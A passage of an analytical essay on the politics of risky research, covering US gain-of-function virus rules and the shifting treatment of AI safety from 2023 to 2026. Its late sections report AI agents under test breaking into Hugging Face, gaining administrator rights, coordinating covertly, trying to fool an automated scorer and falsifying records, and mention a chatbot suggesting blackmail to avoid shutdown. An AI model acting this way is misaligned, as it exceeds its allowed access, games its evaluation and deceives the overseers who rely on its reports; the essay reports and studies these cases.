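Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory was many orders of magnitude lower. An average across laboratories may well overstate the risk at an unusually careful one, but Lipsitch argued that most accidents come from human mistakes, which good equipment does not prevent. Fouchier doubted that further calculation would settle the matter, telling NPR that "in the end it will still be a judgment call."

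The benefits are just as hard to measure. Kawaoka warned in NPR (2014) that continued pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antivirals. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board, argued that more dangerous strains would emerge naturally anyway and researchers needed to stay ahead of them. Lipsitch replied in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that such experiments "have done almost nothing to improve our preparedness" for a pandemic.

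His more specific objection was that every wild strain is different, so showing that one could become contagious in mammals reveals little about the others. That is a strong argument against using the ferret studies to forecast pandemics, but it does not apply to the MERS mice, which researchers needed for testing treatments.

### A review system with a narrow definition

The advisory board's working group concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It proposed a special review for experiments that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. The government adopted a similar definition when it ended the pause in December 2017.

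Under the new system, a group at the Department of Health and Human Services judged proposals by eight criteria. Among other things, the benefits had to justify the risks, and scientists had to show that no safer method would answer their question equally well. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Lipsitch called the system "a small step forward" but saw a flaw in the second requirement. Anyone who asked whether a particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets would meet it, because only a dangerous experiment can answer that question.

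Surveillance was exempt this time, and Inglesby criticised the exemption because a project's purpose does not change how dangerous a new virus is. Officials had risked stopping harmless monitoring in 2014, but the exemption created a risk that they would overlook dangerous work labelled as surveillance. NSABB (2023) later found the definitions of the pathogens subject to review "too narrow". The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, which NIH planned to apply from 6 May 2025.

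### COVID-19 and the virologists

By then the argument had moved from expert panels into party politics. The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a large coronavirus laboratory. It is still unsettled whether the virus came from a laboratory or passed to humans from animals, but suspicion of a laboratory origin turned many Republicans in Congress against gain-of-function research.

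Scientists who spoke publicly about the pandemic faced a lot of abuse. In a 2021 *Nature* survey of 321 scientists who had given interviews about COVID-19, 15% said they had received death threats. The survey covered all pandemic topics, so it cannot show how much of the abuse came from the dispute over the virus's origin.

EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, lost far more. It had spent years collecting bat viruses and warning that one could cause a pandemic, and it had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In January 2025 the government barred it from federal funding for five years. The official reason was that it had failed to properly supervise and report on the Wuhan research. Officials did not find that EcoHealth had caused the pandemic.

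The critics' warnings alone would probably not have produced a ban. They led to a voluntary pause in 2012, but the broader halt of 2014 came only after the accidents. Still, by the time of the pandemic, about eight years of expert argument had given politicians a name for the research they distrusted and draft rules for controlling it.

### The tuberculosis grants

On 5 May 2025, the day before NIH was due to apply the 2024 policy, President Trump signed an order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order counted research as dangerous if it could have significant consequences for society and produced at least one of seven outcomes, including greater harm, easier spread and resistance to treatment.

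In June, NIH said it would end support for such research in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest. It gave scientists until the end of the month to check their own projects. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed the projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension. NIH defended him in a public statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, saying that staff had "inappropriately" decided for themselves which projects were dangerous.

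NIH suspended more than 40 projects, and Memoli had identified another 172 awards for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among those suspended. Twelve of these fell under the clause on resistance to treatment. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies looked for genes that help the bacterium survive antibiotics or the immune system, and some tried to weaken the bacterium.

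The clause has some basis, because a worker who caught a newly resistant strain would be harder to treat. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and drug-resistant strains already circulate, so a laboratory strain is very unlikely to start a sudden pandemic. The disease also kills over a million people a year, and the treatments that the research might produce are badly needed. ASM (2025), a letter from the American Society for Microbiology on behalf of 40 organisations, protested that the suspensions had stopped research "long recognized as essential to public health".

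### The policy of July 2026

The permanent rules took over a year to appear. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks any of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. Scientists may not recreate extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus, or make "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Extending the ban to privately funded research would require a new law, and purely computational research mostly remains legal.

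Projects that merely could produce a banned outcome need approval from a single independent board, which should normally decide within 90 days. Declared emergencies and matters of national security have a 30-day procedure. The policy explicitly does not prohibit the development of vaccines and other medical products, and officials are to weigh such benefits against the risks, according to a footnote.

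NIH director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed the ban, saying it would protect American lives. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that such broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for over a decade, thought the policy might prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall expected the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general.

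The penalties give her fear some basis. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. Someone who wrongly declares a safe project risky loses only time. Cautious scientists will therefore declare too many projects risky, or choose another subject.

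### What each definition covered

| Rule | Pathogens | Projects covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Flu, SARS and MERS viruses | Likely to increase harm or airborne spread in mammals |
| 2017 review | Any with pandemic potential | Likely to make a pathogen highly transmissible and virulent in humans |
| 2025 order and 2026 policy | Any | Could produce one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society |

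All these rules define research by its outcome. They could instead define it by technique, for instance by restricting every genetic change to a flu virus (drafters of AI bills face the same choice). An official can check a technique by reading the proposal, but such a rule would cover much vaccine work and miss a dangerous virus made in another way. A rule about outcomes is closer to the real concern, but it requires somebody to predict the result of an experiment that scientists want to run because they don't know the result.

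An official who fears blame will treat any doubtful project as dangerous, as NIH did in 2025 when it suspended every project on the list. The order applied only to research that could harm society, which might have excluded most of the tuberculosis studies, but Memoli had overruled the staff who tried to make that kind of judgment. A rule about outcomes had begun to restrict research by technique, and microbiologists complained that it in effect covered standard techniques that were decades old.

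Wrongly included projects also waited far longer than in 2014, when the MERS researchers waited two months. About 40 were still on hold in September 2026, about 14 months after NIH suspended them, and about half of these were on tuberculosis. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept them paused until the agency had issued its guidance, due by mid-November, and the new board was in place. If officials met that deadline and the board then took its full 90 days, the first tuberculosis projects could restart in February 2027, about 19 months after they stopped.

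## AI warnings from 2023 to August 2026 and the political reversal

Politicians' attitudes toward AI safety changed between 2023 and August 2026, above all in Washington, though no government suspended safety research the way NIH suspended tuberculosis studies. In 2023 the American and British governments responded to warnings about AI by founding institutes to study its dangers. In 2025 the American vice president told a summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

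### Two letters and two institutes

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its more than 31,000 signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. None of the leading companies stopped training.

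The signatories wanted to halt only the largest training runs. They wanted other research to focus on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret, and they called for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". In terms of the earlier example, they wanted *c* to fall and *s* to rise.

The Center for AI Safety then published its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May, in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement proposed no policy, which made it easier to sign for executives who did not intend to pause AI development.

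Company heads were also warning governments in private. Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. His government had already promised an initial £100 million for a taskforce on AI models. In November 2023 he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. That month he also turned the taskforce into the institute.

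The same week, the United States announced its own institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results.

Even without the warnings, ChatGPT's success would probably have led to some government action. But governments might well have left it to existing regulators of privacy, competition and consumer protection. They would have had little reason to hire scientists to find out whether a chatbot can help someone make anthrax. The warnings therefore helped create the institutes, and that has to be weighed against any later losses at the institutes.

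### The complaint about present harms

Other critics of the AI industry were among the first to object to the pause letter. Its first footnote cites a well-known paper on the harms of language models. Within days, four of that paper's authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary future dangers and ignored people companies were already exploiting.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues set out the reasoning in more detail that summer in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics have limited time, and funders must choose, so making extinction a global priority would take money and attention from problems such as surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions. They did not want research on extreme risks to stop, and they granted that talk of extinction might draw policymakers' attention to AI safety,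 but they worried that using such an emotive subject could backfire.

The argument depends on different AI dangers competing for a fixed sum, but alarm about AI could increase the total. Grants in 2023 suggest that it did, or at least that the competition was mild. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That is about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. On 1 November ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work that focused mainly on present harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so this is weak evidence about later years, but it is consistent with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which reading about extinction did not consistently reduce readers' concern about present harms.

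A different version of the complaint has held up better. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*) that large sums going to opposing camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now see AI safety as a side to take, just when civil rights need more attention.

### The OpenAI board and effective altruism

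On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley concluded that fear of AI had led the directors to sabotage a successful company. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed their "religion" of effective altruism.

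Opponents did cite warnings of catastrophe in this case, but it's doubtful that the warnings caused the dismissal. The directors' stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, and they never claimed that OpenAI had built something dangerous. Effective altruism was also already in disgrace. Sam Bankman-Fried, its richest supporter, had been convicted of fraud earlier that month over the collapse of FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. FTX's charitable fund had supported AI safety work, and its disappearance with the company in 2022 probably cost safety researchers more money than hostile commentary did.

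The crisis may have damaged one research team. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, which would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, was one of the directors who voted against Altman, but he soon regretted it. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products", which suggests commercial pressure as much as revenge. He then started a similar team at Anthropic, so some of the research continued there.

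### The California veto

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to turn the 2023 warnings into American law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. Companies that spent over $100 million training a model would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. These requirements were meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

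OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Some opponents criticized the fear behind it. Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat in Congress whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, complained that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks. Others argued that it would drive companies out of the state, or that nobody would release open models if they were liable for how other people used them.

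Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, although he wrote in his veto message that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the rules depended on a model's size and cost, so they would burden harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. The companies' lobbying and their importance to California's economy probably mattered at least as much as this argument.

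Safety researchers mostly lost benefits they had hoped for, rather than ones they already had. The bill's mandatory audits would have created paid work for evaluators, and university researchers could have used its planned public computing cluster. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker law by the same senator. It kept the plan for a public cluster but dropped the mandatory audits, and it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

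### Vance's speech and the new names

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He had campaigned on doing so, and Republicans had claimed in their platform that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled American ones.

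Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris on 11 February that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He warned European governments against strangling a new industry with rules, and suggested that when a large company asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. He also promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias and cautioned against technology from authoritarian states.

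That last remark is the closest link between the speech and the warnings of 2023, because heads of leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction and then asked for regulation. Otherwise Vance hardly engaged with the idea of catastrophe. His other themes were standard for an administration that disliked regulation, wanted to beat China and believed that technology companies had censored conservatives. If nobody had published either letter, he would probably have given much the same speech without mocking the word "safety".

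Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute three days later. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes would cover. He still cited a report led by Bengio and told the committee that Britain could not ignore the possibility of harm from "the models themselves", so he was not disowning warnings of catastrophe.

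People disagreed about how much had changed. eWeek called the change a significant departure because the institute's original mandate was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. Kyle said in a statement on the UK Parliament website that the name reflected the team's long-standing priorities. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent he was deeply concerned (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The institute's founding documents support Kyle's critics, though most of its best-known tests had concerned weapons, hacking and loss of control.

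The British government dropped the word "safety" and the work on present harms, but kept the study of catastrophe. It wanted good relations with Trump, so it had reason to avoid any suggestion that it was policing speech, and Kyle made the announcement in the same week as Vance's speech. Richards and colleagues might see the change as proof of their argument, but this explanation is simpler.

The American change was more hostile. In March *Wired* reported that NIST had told outside scientists working with its institute to drop "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their goals and to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he did not blame anyone for predicting doom.

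The administration still wanted much of the research. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in interpretability, control and robustness, all branches of safety research. It also assigned CAISI to test models, including Chinese ones, for dangers to national security.

Later that year, critics directly attacked the people giving the warnings. In October, after the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was plainly reacting to a warning, but Anthropic was also resisting the administration's attempts to override state AI laws, and it competed with companies whose investors were close to him.

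### Budgets and staff

Both institutes survived, but on very different scales. The first American figure below is the amount Congress allowed for the new institute in March 2024.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First funding | £100 million initially (2023) | up to $10 million (fiscal 2024) |
| Latest yearly budget | £66 million | up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) |
| Further money | £120 million (announced October 2026) | $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 |

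The AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year, about $88 million. Its technical staff grew from just over 30 in May 2024, nine months before the renaming, to over 100 by March 2026, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). By then it had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its research areas still include alignment, the control of misaligned systems, and whether AI can copy itself or evade its operators. After the renaming it also launched the Alignment Project, which a UK government press release describes as a coalition to fund outside research. The project has over £15 million for grants.

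The Star puts the institute's total backing at £360 million, but that sum covers several years, so it cannot be compared directly with an annual American budget. In October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

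Hostility to AI warnings causes few of the British institute's problems. The institute has no power to regulate, and companies do not tell it how they train their models. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up far higher pay at AI companies to work there. It also keeps much of its research private.

The American centre's budget stayed about where Congress had first set it. A bipartisan *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts its share at $10 million out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. But in June 2026 the administration was asking for much more. NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, set out a plan to raise CAISI from $11 million to $28 million, while the agency's laboratory programmes as a whole would shrink by 14%. (The small difference from Congress's figure may come from how NIST counts.)

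The reasons given for the increase would have been surprising in 2023. CAISI was to speed up innovation, help secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance", test AI for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and analyse Chinese models. Alignment was not on the list. Safety researchers who study hacking could expect more work under this plan, but those who study whether models deceive their makers could be less confident of it.

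Congress was even more supportive. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, called that funding insufficient and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

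Besides its money problems, the centre lacked stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The centre had also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent head. Outside researchers lose most of the value of a laboratory's findings when they cannot read them, so withholding the results may have harmed the field more than a modest budget cut would have.

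The two countries heard the same warnings from many of the same people, and both changed their governing party afterwards. Britain's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, kept the institute a Conservative prime minister had set up and let it grow. The warnings alone therefore can't explain the reversal in Washington. American politicians wanted to please a large domestic industry and win a rivalry with China, and the new president wanted to undo his predecessor's policies. Britain has fewer leading AI companies, and the institute gave its government influence it wouldn't otherwise have had. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to test it.

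Mythos also seems to have changed minds in Washington. The Star reported that by May the Trump administration was considering rules similar to the British approach for vetting AI models.

### Research outside government

Private safety research kept growing through the political reversal. In 2025 Stephen McAleese, a writer on AI safety, estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research, up from 300 in 2022. The number in related work, such as policy and advocacy, had risen from about 100 to 500. These are rough counts from lists of known organisations and do not cover 2026, but errors would have to be very large to hide a decline.

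The warnings did not cause all of this growth. Researchers at Georgetown University found that the number of papers on AI safety roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, before either letter, though safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. As AI advances, more people will study its faults whether or not anyone warns of extinction.

Donors also kept funding safety research. In February 2025, the month of Vance's speech, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) offered $40 million for technical safety research. Grants about as large as Redwood's $36 million were still available in 2026. The field depends on a few rich people, so this mainly shows that they had not changed their minds. AI companies do not publish comparable figures for their safety spending, and the breakup of OpenAI's team suggests that a company can abandon a research promise without political pressure.

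### The industry's political groups

Funding to oppose AI regulation grew much faster. In August 2025, investors and AI executives founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It had raised more than $50 million by the end of that year (The Texas Tribune, 2026) and over $100 million by June 2026, when it had taken part in nearly 30 races (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). In July it still had $31 million in reserve (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

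The group wants a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS calls the industry's euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Congress had rejected limits on state AI laws twice in 2025, the first time in a 99–1 Senate vote. Some opponents of the limits expected catastrophe, while others wanted to protect children, musicians or states' rights.

These groups do cite warnings of catastrophe. The Inquirer reported that they call AI safety advocates "doomers" who hold back American progress and want rules that favour Anthropic. Sacks, who has since left the White House and started his own super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. In spring 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed inflammatory warnings. An online account in the suspect's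 name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But companies usually lobby against costly rules, and these companies would have done so even if the rules had covered only deepfakes and jobs.

Supporters of AI regulation also had money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour such regulation. By June "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported a separate count in which AI-focused groups of all kinds had spent $43.3 million on congressional races alone. Fortune reported that AI companies were getting very little in return, though Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology industry group, told the magazine it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.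 The spending had also made AI a more visible issue for voters, which the industry probably did not want.

None of the campaigns attacked safety research itself. OpenAI, whose president helped finance Leading the Future, even asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The risk to researchers was less direct. If Hickok is right and politicians now treat AI safety as one side in a fight, some will judge test results by who paid for them.

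### Public opinion and the social media creators

The public did not turn against safety along with the administration. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and it was still 50% in June 2025. The increase coincided with the two letters but also with the spread of ChatGPT, so the polls cannot show whether people were reacting to the letters or to ChatGPT. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, a few months after Vance's speech, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

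The public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, however, according to the Seismic Foundation. Safety advocates had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading experts and officials. In 2026, as discontent about AI rose in both parties, some advocates set out to persuade the general public.

Groups warning about AI paid people who already had audiences. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made concerned AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had financed 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. All the videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One of its paid collaborations reached 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored reached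 1.8 million. Hank Green, the show's host, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

High view counts do not show that anyone changed their mind, and chasing them can distort research. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video drew few views until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from further down in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Anthropic's researchers had described an artificial test. If viewers later decide that the title misled them, they may blame the researchers as well as Spartz.

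The campaign also competed with research for people. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control. A couple of years later he decided that the field had plenty of such research but too few people who could explain it. By 2026 he was teaching creators how to tell strangers in bars that everyone might die, and had appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary.

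## The AI warnings of September 2026 and the campaign against safety groups

In September 2026 a little-known researcher announced his resignation online, and his warning about AI reached more than 100 million people overnight, many times the audience of any video that safety groups had sponsored. Within a week the president was calling fears of AI a hoax, and the Pentagon was attacking the movement that pays for much independent safety research. The alarm had begun two months before the resignation, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers.

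### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. The tests used a set of problems called ExploitGym and fewer safeguards than usual. Between 9 and 13 July the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI code and models. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

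OpenAI let three outsiders study what had happened: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked for six days in July and August and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

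Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains that the agents already knew how to get the answers to their test, although it had first looked as if they were stealing them. They wrongly expected an automated scorer to check whether they had found each answer in the intended way, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool it. Agents also falsified records of what they had done. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

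Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The investigation could not confirm or refute her judgment. The three outsiders did not examine the agents' access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, where the agents had also gained full administrator rights. They had used an OpenAI model to help read thousands of pages of transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also depended on OpenAI's consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wanted a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testimony, and that could work with groups like METR.

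The break-in created demand for outside testing well before September. By 22 July Representative Greg Casar was calling for regular, mandatory independent tests, according to Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). A news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu describes a bipartisan House bill, proposed days after OpenAI's announcement, under which government-accredited auditors would examine the most powerful models. California's legislature passed a bill on independent verification organisations, which CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* discusses alongside METR's findings. In July, nearly 1,400 technology company employees asked the American government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

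### A resignation, an estimate and an essay

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training models. On 8 September he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that he was leaving the industry. He warned that some of the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

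His complaint was narrower than that sentence suggests. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure to compete, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. In an interview for Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that it would have to cut corners.

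The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The figure was a personal estimate that no experiment could confirm, but it carried weight because his job is to solve the problem he was describing.

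Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI that week. In a letter to Sam Altman that Axios obtained (*Scoop*, 2026), he gave OpenAI's own findings about the break-in as his reason and added that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of extinction above 10%.

The following weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

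Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He thought the proposed pause of 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models were worth studying, so an extra year or two now would be valuable. In the terms of the earlier worked example, he wanted *c* to fall at the point where *s* was most productive. (In November he delayed Anthropic's own next model.)

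Amodei's plan began with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, who would check that a company kept its safety promises and would report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and he named METR as an example of a suitable group. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, and their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

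### What the polls measured

Public First polled Americans online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Russian state agency Sputnik published a fuller breakdown, though without the sample size. It reported that 17% thought such an outcome almost certain, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small risk, and 7% no risk.

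The total of 63% therefore combines people who expect extinction with people who may think it quite unlikely. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning, so someone who chose it could have had a lower figure in mind than Hubinger's. The policy questions are easier to interpret. Respondents preferred pausing the development of more advanced systems to continuing it, by 48% to 31%. They were more evenly divided on whether to fall behind other countries for the sake of safety, with 43% willing and 37% preferring to run the risk and stay ahead.

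None of the earlier surveys asked the same questions, so the nearest comparisons are rough.

| Pollster | Date | Subject of the question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | spring 2025 | Want rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slows | 80% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) | 30 September 2026 | Support independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% |
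| Pew | June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% |
| Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | See at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 30 September 2026 | Concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

Support for safety rules was already so high in 2025 that it had little room to rise. Attention to the subject probably changed more than opinion did. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI's importance to the public had risen more in one week than in the previous year. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after the same run of warnings.

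Forlini suggests that hostility to AI grew after officials began attacking the people giving the warnings, and cites the 63% figure. The dates do not support this. President Trump's main posts appeared on 14 September, in the middle of the three days of polling, and there was no earlier round for comparison. The break-in had also been in the news since July, so the poll can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of a real incident.

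Growing fear of AI did not lead the public to demand an end to AI research. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

### The president's "hoax" and the attack on effective altruism

In a series of posts on 14 September, Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and compared them to the investigation of his ties to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That day he also phoned the All-In Summit, a technology conference, during an on-stage interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

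In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) traces part of this to Trump's Silicon Valley allies. The previous week, David Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. Trump had favoured rapid AI development from the start, but he now treated the warnings as an attack on himself.

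Other officials attacked effective altruism. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian". In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described how the administration was portraying the movement's members as the enemy.

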